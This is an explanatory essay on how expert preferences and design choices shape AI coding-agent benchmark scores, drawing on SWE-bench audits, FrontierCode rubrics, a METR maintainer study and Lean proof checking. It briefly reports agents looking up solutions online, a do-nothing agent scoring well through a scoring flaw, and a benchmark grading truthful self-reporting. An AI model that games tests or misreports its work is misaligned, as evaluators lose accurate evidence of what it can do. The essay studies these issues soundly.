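# Human preference in evaluation criteria: expert judgement and reproducible measurement in the testing of AI agents

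## How does human judgement enter an AI agent's score?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a code editor or web browser. Its core is usually a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. A model alone answers one prompt and stops, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a vocabulary guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It becomes an agent when engineers surround it with software, called a harness or scaffold, that runs the tools, returns the results and controls what information the model keeps between steps.

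A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring what a system does on them. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known for agents, has 500 real problems reported in open-source software, each with small programs that test whether a fix works. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also describes the scores as an input to the company's decisions about deployment and safety.

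SWE-bench Verified relies on automatic checks, which are programs that decide pass or fail without human judgement at grading time. Some newer benchmarks also require that an expert would accept the work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the company Cognition that scores an agent's code by whether the people in charge of a software project would accept it. Researchers disagree about whether this requirement makes a score more or less informative. But human choices shape the score of every benchmark, including those that no expert grades.

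### From a task to a published score

In an invented example, a free calendar program crashes in non-leap years if a user has saved a birthday on 29 February. An agent receives the user's complaint and a copy of the code. It has to fix the bug and write a half-page report for the maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter the project.

Before an agent is scored, someone has to decide which tasks belong in the benchmark. That choice depends on the construct, the quality the benchmark's makers want to measure. A collection of crash reports may be a fair sample of "skill at repairing software" but a poor one of "usefulness to a maintainer", who also needs new features and documentation. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure,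 and they classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. They treat a benchmark's tasks as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. In 12.3% of cases, the makers had taken all their tasks from readily available datasets.

Benchmark designers also choose how to word the task. Lu and colleagues made their task descriptions about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark, because they wanted the agent to work out the maintainer's intent from the same context a human contributor would have.

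Then the makers need criteria. A criterion is one stated condition for grading the work, and a rubric is a list of weighted criteria that add up to a score. The table shows two versions of a rubric for the calendar task, along with the work of two imaginary agents.

| Criterion | Weight, version 1 | Weight, version 2 | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The birthday no longer causes a crash | 40 | 40 | met | met |
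| The program's older tests still pass | 20 | 20 | met | met |
| The fix uses the project's existing date function | 20 | 10 | not met | met |
| The report names the cause | 10 | 10 | met | met |
| A non-programmer can follow the report | 10 | 20 | met | not met |

Agent B leads by 90 points to 80 with the weights of version 1, and agent A leads by the same margin with those of version 2, although neither agent's work has changed. If the pass mark were 85, the weights would decide which agent passed and which failed. FrontierCode's maintainers also mark some criteria as blockers, and work that misses any blocker scores zero. If the calendar's maintainer made the date function a blocker, agent A would score zero under either version. Lu and colleagues call the design of rubrics "inherently subjective" and say that it requires expertise in the field.

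A program can check the first two rows of the table, but judging whether a non-programmer can follow the report takes a human reader, either expert or lay, or an AI grader, which is a language model used in place of a human judge. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the options. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject valid work that departs from the expected pattern. Human experts provide the standard of quality but are slow and expensive. AI graders can handle open-ended work, but their verdicts vary and need to be calibrated against human judgements. Instead of using a rubric, a grader can also make a pairwise comparison, saying only which of two pieces of work is better. In the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, all from 2024 or earlier, exact matching against a known answer was by far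 the most common method. It was used at least in part by 81.3% of them, compared with 17.1% for AI graders and 13.0% for human ratings.

Finally, someone has to turn many grades into one number. If two graders disagree about the report, the makers can average their marks, take the stricter one or call in a third person. Agents also vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose an agent repairs the calendar in 75% of its attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, about 42%. According to Anthropic's guide, the first measure is useful where one good answer is enough, and the second where customers expect the same service every time. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort, averaged the five results at each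 level, and published each model's highest average. These decisions are all defensible, but a reader cannot infer them from the final percentage alone.

### Judgement inside an automatic check

The person who writes an automatic check makes the judgements it depends on, and running it requires no further judgement. The complaint about the calendar mentions only a crash, so the test's author has to decide where a 29 February birthday should appear in an ordinary year. If the test expects 1 March, an agent that chose 28 February fails every time anyone runs the test.

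OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests can reject a correct fix. Each task in the benchmark has two sets of tests, which the agent never sees. One set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. The other should pass both before and after, to show that the fix has broken nothing else. In this task, from a tool that inspects Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the programmer who made the original fix happened to choose. The problem description never mentions that name, so an agent whose equally good fix uses another one fails at the import.

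OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. The tests enforced details of this sort in 35.5% of those tasks. The share across all 500 tasks is probably much lower, since the company reviewed ones that a strong model struggled with. Its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro attributes such strictness to programmers having written the tests to validate one particular change, rather than to define what every acceptable solution has in common.

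Test authors can also be too generous. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow anyone to change, and the scoring rule counts an empty reply to them as a success. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anthropic reports the opposite error on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where its Opus 4.5 model failed a task after finding a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution.

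### Fact, prediction and preference

Suppose a maintainer reviews agent A's patch (its proposed change to the code) and rejects it. She might say that the calendar still crashes when the user changes time zone, or that the patch duplicates logic found elsewhere in the program, so someone will eventually update one copy and forget the other. Or she might simply want dates handled the way the project has always handled them.

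The time-zone crash is a fact that anyone can check by running the program. The forgotten copy is a prediction. Evidence could confirm it, but only after other people have worked on the code for months or years, and the benchmark has to be scored now. The wish for the usual style is an expert preference, meaning a qualified person's ranking of acceptable alternatives, which another qualified person could reject without making a factual error. Expert judgement is broader and covers the maintainer's whole verdict, which may combine all of these, and a bare "reject" does not show which ones it rests on.

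Google's account of its code review process describes three separate approvals for a single change. A colleague confirms that the code does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the codebase considers questions such as "Will this code be easy or difficult to maintain?" Someone qualified in the programming language checks style and good practice. These approvals correspond closely but imperfectly to fact, prediction and preference. Once a company has written down a style rule, whether a patch follows it is largely a matter of fact, even if the rule began as somebody's taste. Google also tells reviewers not to propose alternatives out of personal opinion, which suggests that some do.

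In one FrontierCode task, the score depends on both a prediction and a preference. The agent had to send all of a program's warning messages through one new function. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way. Lu and colleagues object that a later programmer might change where the function sends its messages, and the remaining lines would then still go to the old place. This is a reasonable prediction, but the rubric treats the problem as a blocker, so the patch scores zero. That penalty reflects a preference about how heavily a possible future fault should count against code that works today, and a different maintainer might have taken off only a few points.

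### Validity and reliability

Validity is how well a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure, and reliability is how consistently repeated grading of the same work gives the same result.

A bathroom scale that always reads exactly three kilograms too heavy is reliable but wrong. Another scale is off by up to three kilograms in either direction, with no bias towards heavy or light. Its individual readings are unreliable, but it is valid in the sense that the average of a hundred readings will be close to the true weight. The test that imports `get_annotation` is like the first scale because it repeats the same error every time. A panel of maintainers who disagree may be like the second, provided that their differences cancel out.

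Testing specialists disagree about whether an unreliable measure can be valid. On the traditional view, unreliability limits validity because a reading that is mostly noise carries little information. Learning Spy's *When assessment fails*, an essay on school examinations, reports a rival view that validity means freedom from systematic error. It cites the assessment scholar Pamela Moss, who argued that validity can exist without consistency among independent measures. Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that the answer depends on what "reliability" means. A valid test can lack reliability in the sense of a particular statistic, such as the correlation between graders, but it must be reliable in the sense of providing evidence credible enough for the intended conclusion. This distinction applies well to benchmarks, where a hundred noisy verdicts may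 be enough to rank two agents, but one noisy verdict is weak evidence about a single patch.

### Rerunning, regrading and rebuilding

People who call a benchmark score reproducible may mean different things. An agent rerun on the calendar task will probably write a different patch, perhaps a worse one, and a change to the harness can also change the result. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, uses the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page also notes a significant upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026. Epoch's score for a model can therefore differ from the developer's even though both use the same tests. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers freeze the whole environment at release and avoid live websites, whose contents change.

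Regrading means grading the same patch and report again. A well-built automatic check should return the same verdict, though a maintainer may reach a different one. Regrading can also use a different kind of grader. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed maintainers patches from Epoch's earlier runs. (A PR, or pull request, is a formal proposal to change a project's code.) The agents did no new work, so any change in the scores came from the grading.

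To rebuild the test, another team would start from its published description, find its own bugs, write its own rubric and recruit its own maintainers. The team should not expect the same percentages, but if the construct is sound, the agents should rank in roughly the same order. For FrontierCode, this may be the only check open to most outsiders, because Lu and colleagues do not plan to release the tasks, for fear that they would end up in training data. They do offer the evaluation to model developers.

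### The case for experts and the case against

Supporters of including expert judgement in the score argue that a benchmark measures the wrong thing without it. Their best figures come from a METR study in which four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by agents and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing who or what had written them. METR scaled both the maintainers' acceptance rate and the automatic score so that the human patches stood at 100%. On that scale, the agents' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their automatic score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, but in others the maintainer found that the patch did not solve the problem or that it broke other code, so the tests had missed objective failures as well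 as matters of preference. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because they had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

Opponents hold that nobody can properly check or compare a score that includes expert judgement, and one figure from the same study supports them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the project had previously accepted. The conditions may explain part of this, since the reviewers worked on old versions of the code without their usual automatic tools, but METR still sees some subjectivity in the last step before acceptance. A score based on such verdicts depends on which maintainers took part, so scores from different panels may not be comparable. Anthropic defines a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, a standard that many questions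 of style will not meet. Consistent practices for validity and reproducibility are also "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency about a draft guide.

Much of this disagreement depends on the construct, meaning what a benchmark's developers claim to measure. If they claim to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept the work, the maintainers' tastes are part of the construct. If they claim to measure skill at repairing software, the same tastes may be a bias, a systematic difference in scores caused by something outside the stated construct. Agent A's failure to use the calendar's existing date function counts against it as a contributor to the project but has little bearing on whether it can fix a bug.

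## Can an agent be scored without anyone's preferences?

Some argue that no one can score an agent without relying on somebody's preferences, because people build benchmarks to help someone decide how useful an agent would be, and that depends on what people want from it. On this view, a valid criterion must contain somebody's preference, and if a benchmark seems to contain none, its makers have put one in without saying so.

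This argument is overstated at each step, but the calendar program shows why it is appealing. A crash matters because users want to open their calendars, and logic alone doesn't make it worse than a birthday shown on the wrong day.

Benchmarks also serve purposes other than judging usefulness. OpenAI uses coding results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, where what a model can do matters whether or not anyone wants it done. Epoch AI argued that a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium problems in Python software by itself, most of them less than an hour's work for an engineer. That claim is about an ability and need not involve a maintainer's approval. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that people track abilities only because they care about the consequences,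 but that preference affects what people decide to do with the score, not the score itself.

The claim that usefulness depends on what people want is harder to dispute, but everyone concerned shares some wants. For example, nobody who uses a calendar program wants it to crash. No qualified person would reject that wish, so it is not an expert preference. The argument is invalid because the fact that somebody wants something doesn't imply that qualified people could reasonably differ about it.

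It is still true, more narrowly, that when qualified people want different things from acceptable work, a usefulness score has to favour some of their preferences or balance them. How much of an agent's work this applies to is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from software.

### What maintainers turned down

In its March 2026 study, METR compared SWE-bench Verified's tests with maintainers' verdicts on 296 patches written by agents. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR recruited the four reviewers by cold email, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool).

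The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection: a fault in the core function, damage to other code, or poor code quality. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. In the main analysis they saw only patches that had passed the automatic tests, and METR counted all the others as rejections. To check this assumption, METR showed them 31 patches from 27 tasks that had failed the tests. A valid patch had failed in only one of those tasks.

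METR adjusted the maintainers' acceptance rates before calculating the gap of about 24 percentage points between them and the automatic score. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which the projects had already merged (added to their code), so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted score would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The automatic score needed no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap is 34.9 points.

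Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers accept 68% of the agent patches that are as good as the merged human ones, and none of the rest. If *q* is the share of an agent's patches that are that good, the acceptance rate is 0.68*q*, and dividing by 0.68 gives *q*. An acceptance rate of 34% then implies that *q* is 50%. But if maintainers also accept 10% of the worse patches by mistake, then 0.34 = 0.68*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*), and *q* is about 41%. The 50% estimate could also be too low. Although the review was blind, METR grants that the maintainers may have recognised a machine's habits or remembered a human patch from when it was merged. If that made them stricter with agents, so that they accepted only 60% of the good patches and none of the rest, *q* would be about 57%.

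The adjustment also treats the rejected human patches as noise, though some of those rejections may reflect standards that a project has raised since it merged the code. The sample of 47 human patches is also small. By the usual formula, the 95% margin around 68% is about 13 points in each direction, so the adjusted score in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published margins do not include this uncertainty.

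These doubts are more about the size of the gap than about whether it exists. Before the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was between a third and a half of the automatic score. For noise alone to explain that, maintainers would have to reject at least half of all good patches, but they rejected 32% of the human-written ones.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from preference. METR also asked the maintainers how far each patch had progressed towards something they could merge. About 85% of the human patches reached 80% or more, so much of the disagreement over human work concerned finishing touches. But when METR counted every patch that reached 80% as a success, the agents' scores were still roughly half of their automatic ones, so objections to finishing touches cannot account for most of the gap. A better test could also have caught the patches that failed to fix the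 problem, without relying on anyone's preferences. The study is therefore good evidence that the tests missed much of what maintainers care about, but weaker evidence that no test could have found it.

The best support for including preferences comes from comparing the models. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, so a buyer who looked only at the tests would have considered them about equal, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The progress from one Claude model to the next also depends on whether tests or maintainers judge the patches. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional patches were badly written, and the share that maintainers accepted hardly changed. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, which barely affected its test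 results.

The adjusted gap also differed by project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell whether the difference comes from the projects or the reviewers.

METR puts little weight on its finding about trends. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the standard error (the typical error from sampling) was 5.5, so the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the maintainers' rate rose faster than the automatic one. The evidence for a gap between the two scores themselves is much stronger. METR also estimated how long a task would take a human if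 a model succeeds at it half the time. For Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when the tests judged success and 8 minutes when the maintainers did.

METR objects to inferring from a score of 60% that an agent can deal with 60% of real problems. It does not conclude that benchmarks are uninformative or that people should stop using them to compare models. It also expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and house style.

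### One programmer's choice as a requirement

Automatic tests can also enforce a preference that nobody meant to include. OpenAI tried to prevent this when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit still found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it examined (59.4%). OpenAI had picked hard tasks for the audit, so that share doesn't describe the whole benchmark, but even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, the 82 would make up 16% of it. If no agent could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, an agent that lacked it could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

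OpenAI sorted most of the faults into two kinds. Narrow tests, which require an unstated detail such as the name `get_annotation`, affected 35.5% of the audited tasks. Wide tests, which check for functions that the description didn't specify, affected 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other faults.

One wide test comes from SymPy, a computer algebra library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and a given number *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that the function missed the answer *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a*. The programmer who fixed this also fixed two other reported problems in the same change and wrote tests for all three. The benchmark's description includes only the report about zero. Agents often fixed that problem but failed the tests because they had not fixed the other two.

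The SymPy test is unfair because one programmer happened to bundle three jobs together, not because of anyone's preference. The narrow test is more relevant to the argument about preferences. The author of `get_annotation` could have given the function almost any name, and a colleague could have preferred a different one without being wrong, so the choice fits the definition of an expert preference. Once the test imported that name, any other name became an error, and the published score counted it the same as a patch that did not work.

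A test of this kind can reward the wrong ability. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 supplied it, and its written reasoning referred to Django's introduction of such a parameter around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. An equally skilled agent with no memory of Django's release notes would have failed, so part of the score measured knowledge of one programmer's decision.

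After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and two groups reviewed them. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

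The two groups differed most over tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes through. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1% for the researchers and their agents. Some disagreement was to be expected, because whether a test covers enough of a feature depends on what a reviewer thinks the complete feature includes. OpenAI also changed its terms between the audits, replacing wide tests with "underspecified prompts". A mismatch between a test and the task description can count as a fault in either, depending on which one a reviewer treats as defining the task.

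Supporters of the necessity argument can cite the audits, which found preferences in tests that looked purely objective. But the examples also show a way to remove those preferences. A test can run the program and check the output, whatever its functions are called. OpenAI's ideal is a test whose result does not depend on unimportant details of implementation. Deciding which details are unimportant still takes some knowledge of the project. A function's name matters a great deal if thousands of other programs call it, but not if only the patch itself uses it. In most cases, anyone can tell which is true by checking what calls the function.

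### Games, speed and proofs

The argument that evaluation requires human preferences is weakest where success has an exact definition. The rules of chess determine who has won, even if grandmasters disagree about whether the victory was elegant. If a benchmark claims to measure how often an agent beats a particular opponent under particular rules, the score measures exactly that. Someone still has to choose the opponent and the time allowed for each move, and those choices can change which of two agents scores higher. But they are choices about what to measure, and nobody's preferences affect the scoring once the game has started.

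Measuring running speed depends almost as little on preference. Everyone who times a program gets the same result, apart from small variations between runs. But preferences can enter when a benchmark's makers combine several timings. For example, one version of the calendar program might open a small calendar in 1 second and a large one in 20 seconds, while a second version takes 2 seconds and 10 seconds. If half of all calendars are large, the second version is faster on average, at 6 seconds against 10.5. If only one in twenty is large, the first is faster, at 1.95 seconds against 2.4. Data on how people use the program might settle which mixture to use. But if different groups of users have different calendars, somebody has to decide whose waiting time counts, unless one version is faster for both sizes.

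Computer-checked proofs are the most impressive case, because the work can be as hard as any that people do. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or an AI system can write out a theorem and its proof, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard uses this check to grade AI systems. A solution only has to be correct and pass the automatic tests. The organisers say they are not trying to measure whether a system writes readable or reusable code.

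The organisers' taste influenced which problems they chose. They wanted some "genuine mathematical subtlety" and a set that was mostly, but not entirely, too hard for existing models. But expert preference plays no part in the grading. A mathematician who dislikes a proof cannot lower its grade, and readers can see from the rules that elegance earns no credit. The score is therefore a valid measure of a narrow construct.

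Work without a proof checker can share some of this objectivity. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a benchmark of 50 physics problems whose solutions had never been published. On nearly 90% of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the answers supplied by the contributing physicists. When the benchmark's makers showed the model those answers and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in the physicists' work instead. Its true score was 49 out of 50. One of the contributors, Andreas Karch, has admitted that a wrong answer was his. The physicists' answers could be corrected by better calculations, but a maintainer's preference for handling dates in the project's usual way could not.

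### What a proof checker leaves to people

Even with proofs, the kernel checks a proof of the statement as someone has written it in Lean, which may differ from the theorem mathematicians have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so the Lean version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

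That slip would come to light quickly, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof may go through. The code may also prove something other than the advertised result. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a benchmark that awarded a point for every paper with working Lean code would have counted them all.

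A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, faced this problem when it examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof shows that it is mathematically well defined. According to Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question for the committee was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues say they compared the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the written one.

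They found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak because it did not establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

This was expert judgement, but little of it looks like preference. If two physicists disagree about whether a formal definition matches the standard one, they can work out what each definition implies, and will usually find that one of them is mistaken. The committee responded by writing down further conditions that a computer could check, rather than by voting on whether the theorem felt right. Experts would still have some choice where a field has no agreed definition, or has several that are not equivalent. The Yang–Mills case therefore counts against the claim that every valid score needs a preference, but supports the more modest claim that somebody has to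 judge what a score is about.

That judgement can be a lot of work. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, writes from experience of a project that connected two large bodies of Lean code to prove a famous conjecture in algebra. Someone has to check that the definitions mean what mathematicians expect, and check again after each update. Because the checking is laborious, people are tempted to build on definitions that nobody has read, which Guu calls accumulating "semantic debt". The kernel still accepts the code, so a benchmark built on such a library could give reproducible verdicts about statements whose meaning had changed.

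How useful the checker's result is also depends on what is being graded. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) studied cases in which an AI system translates a written proof into Lean. One is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Such a Lean proof can still show that the theorem is true, as long as the formal statement is right, but it does not show that the written argument is correct, because the computer has checked a different argument.

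People still rely on preference when they rank proofs that are all correct. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that begins where one of his own papers stopped. He guessed that he might need an afternoon to check the calculations, but he would still not know why anyone would have thought of the approach or what else it could prove. A mathematician who only wants to use the theorem may reasonably not care about this. The Yang–Mills committee also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind its construction. That is a fault by scholarly norms, and no proof checker will find it.

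### Outcomes in place of opinions

If experts' opinions vary, a benchmark could measure outcomes instead, such as how much time an agent saves or how much of its code is still in use a year later. Researchers could then check predictions against results. Given a year and enough patches, for instance, they could find out whether duplicated code leads to more faults, and how many.

Evidence on time saved suggests that outcomes can differ sharply from test scores. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the day could complete between 40% and 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without help. The maintainers' later verdicts make the slowdown a little less puzzling, because code that passes its tests may still need a good deal of work. Both results concern models from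 2025 or before, so their sizes are weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

Measuring time saved requires a way to decide when the work is finished, however. METR suggests that a future study could compare how long agents and humans take to produce a finished patch. In an open-source project, a patch is finished when a maintainer accepts it. A stricter maintainer makes the agent look slower, so the measurement still depends on the maintainer's preferences. Researchers could instead count a patch as finished when it passes a fixed set of tests, but they would then miss any problems the tests don't detect.

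A score based on time also depends on whose time is counted. Suppose an agent saves a contributor 60 minutes on the calendar repair, but adds 20 minutes to the maintainer's review and later confuses another programmer for 50 minutes. If every minute counts equally, the project has lost 10 minutes. The contributor is still an hour better off, and the maintainer, who may be an unpaid volunteer, might say that her minutes should count double. All three times can be measured with a clock, but the measurements don't determine how to weight them.

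Survival of code is a poorer measure. Bad code often lasts because people are afraid to change it, and a project may delete good code when it drops a feature. A maintainer may also rewrite a working patch because she dislikes its style, so the score still reflects her preferences, but a year late and with a lot of chance mixed in. METR expects that maintainers may come to review code quite differently as agents write and review more of it. Survival rates from different years might therefore not be comparable.

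Outcomes also take time to observe, and when a result arrives after a year, the developer has probably replaced the model it describes. Outcomes may therefore be most useful for testing the experts rather than the agents. If patches that maintainers reject as hard to maintain do cause more trouble later than accepted ones, a benchmark's makers have good reason to trust such verdicts on new work. Otherwise, the objection was a preference, and the makers can decide openly whether to measure it.

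## How is an expert's preference turned into a grading criterion?

A maintainer can usually say which of two working patches she would rather merge. To include her preference in a benchmark, somebody has to write it down so that other people or a program can apply it to patches she has never seen. Lu and colleagues describe how Cognition did this for FrontierCode, which the company advertises as a measure of code quality and "subtle human preferences".

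### What the maintainers wrote

More than 20 open-source developers wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks, using 36 projects they help run. They spent over 40 hours on each task. Many of the projects' standards probably reflect only one person's judgement, since so few developers covered so many projects.

For each task, the developer wrote a rubric, marked every criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker, and set its weight. The developer would refuse to merge a patch that fails a blocker, for example because it gives wrong results, is slow, or changes unrelated files. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability and style. The developers could check a criterion in six ways.

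| Method | What happens | The patch passes if | Role of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A program runs hidden tests on the patch | All the tests pass | None |
| Command | A program runs a command, such as a style check | The command reports success | None |
| Reverse-classical | A program runs the agent's own tests on the original code | The tests fail | None |
| Adaptive classical | A program runs tests that fit the details of the patch | The adapted tests pass | Edits the tests or the code beforehand |
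| Scope | A program checks which files changed and by how much | The change stays within limits | Sometimes judges the kind of change |
| Prompt | A model compares the patch with a written description | Its mark reaches a threshold | Gives the verdict |

An AI grader always gives the verdict in the prompt method and sometimes does in the scope method. In the adaptive method, a language model only prepares the test, but its edits can still determine the result. Suppose a test for the calendar program calls a function `birthday_in_year`, but the agent named its function `yearly_date`. Changing the name in the test is harmless, and would have prevented the failures over `get_annotation`. But if the test expects 28 February and the agent's function returns 1 March, changing the expected date would remove the requirement the test checks.

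The reverse method exposes useless tests, because a test that passes on the unrepaired calendar can't detect the crash. It works less well when a task adds something new, because any test that calls a new function will fail on the original code, where the function doesn't exist, even if it checks very little.

### One blocker can cost everything

A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria. Cognition also publishes a pass rate, which is the share of attempts that meet every blocker. The weights don't affect the pass rate.

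Claude Opus 4.8 led the benchmark in June 2026 with a score of 34.3% on its 100 hardest tasks. No patch can score above 100%, so the model must have met every blocker in at least 34.3% of its attempts. If the patches that met every blocker scored 85% on average, they made up about 40% of attempts, and the model lost about 60 points to blockers and 6 to the other criteria. Whether a criterion is a blocker therefore probably affects the score much more than its exact weight does.

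Failing a blocker also has worse consequences in the benchmark than in a real project. A maintainer who dislikes one line of a patch asks the contributor to change it, which may take a minute. In FrontierCode the agent can't revise its patch, so the same objection means a zero for the whole task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a rule introduced in the revised benchmark, under which Cognition also gives an attempt a zero if it finds that the agent unfairly looked up the solution on the internet.

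Other benchmarks separate blockers from non-blockers differently. *sudo L7* (2026) presents 60 software tasks with 1,287 criteria, most of them sorted into four levels of severity. An attempt passes only if it meets all of its task's criteria in the top two levels, which total 374, or about six per task. If an agent had a 90% chance of meeting each of six such criteria, independently of the others, it would pass only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The rubrics are especially strict about whether the agent reports truthfully on its own work, and 66 of the 90 criteria on that subject can fail an attempt. FrontierCode's published list of grading categories covers the patch and the agent's tests but not honest reporting.

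Strict rules might be worth having if they separate agents that easier tests rank together. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) offers some evidence of this from a coding benchmark that gives partial credit, but not for changes a reviewer would reject. Four models that had finished within 0.9 points of each other on another benchmark, DeepSWE, were 34.8 points apart on this one. The paper calls the comparison indicative, because the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, harnesses and scoring. A wide spread also isn't evidence of validity, since a rubric that gave half its marks for British spelling might separate the same four models very well.

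### Two patches that behave the same

On FrontierCode's warning-message task, Claude Opus 4.8 scored zero because it sent only the first line of each long warning through the new function. The task comes from jsonschema, a program written in C++, and the function is called `LOG_WARNING`. With an invented message, the maintainer's preferred style looks like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This file is old.\n"
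              << "Please update it.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something closer to this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This file is old.\n";
std::cerr << "Please update it.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the standard C++ name for the error output, where `LOG_WARNING` also sends its text. The blocker requires code that issues a long warning to call the function "idiomatically", meaning in the customary way. This sounds like a preference, but Lu and colleagues defend it with their prediction about a later change to the function.

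Part of that prediction is easy to check today. A tester could make `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, run both versions, and see where each line ends up. In Claude's version the second line would still go to the error output. A benchmark could include this as an automatic check, without anyone having to decide what is idiomatic.

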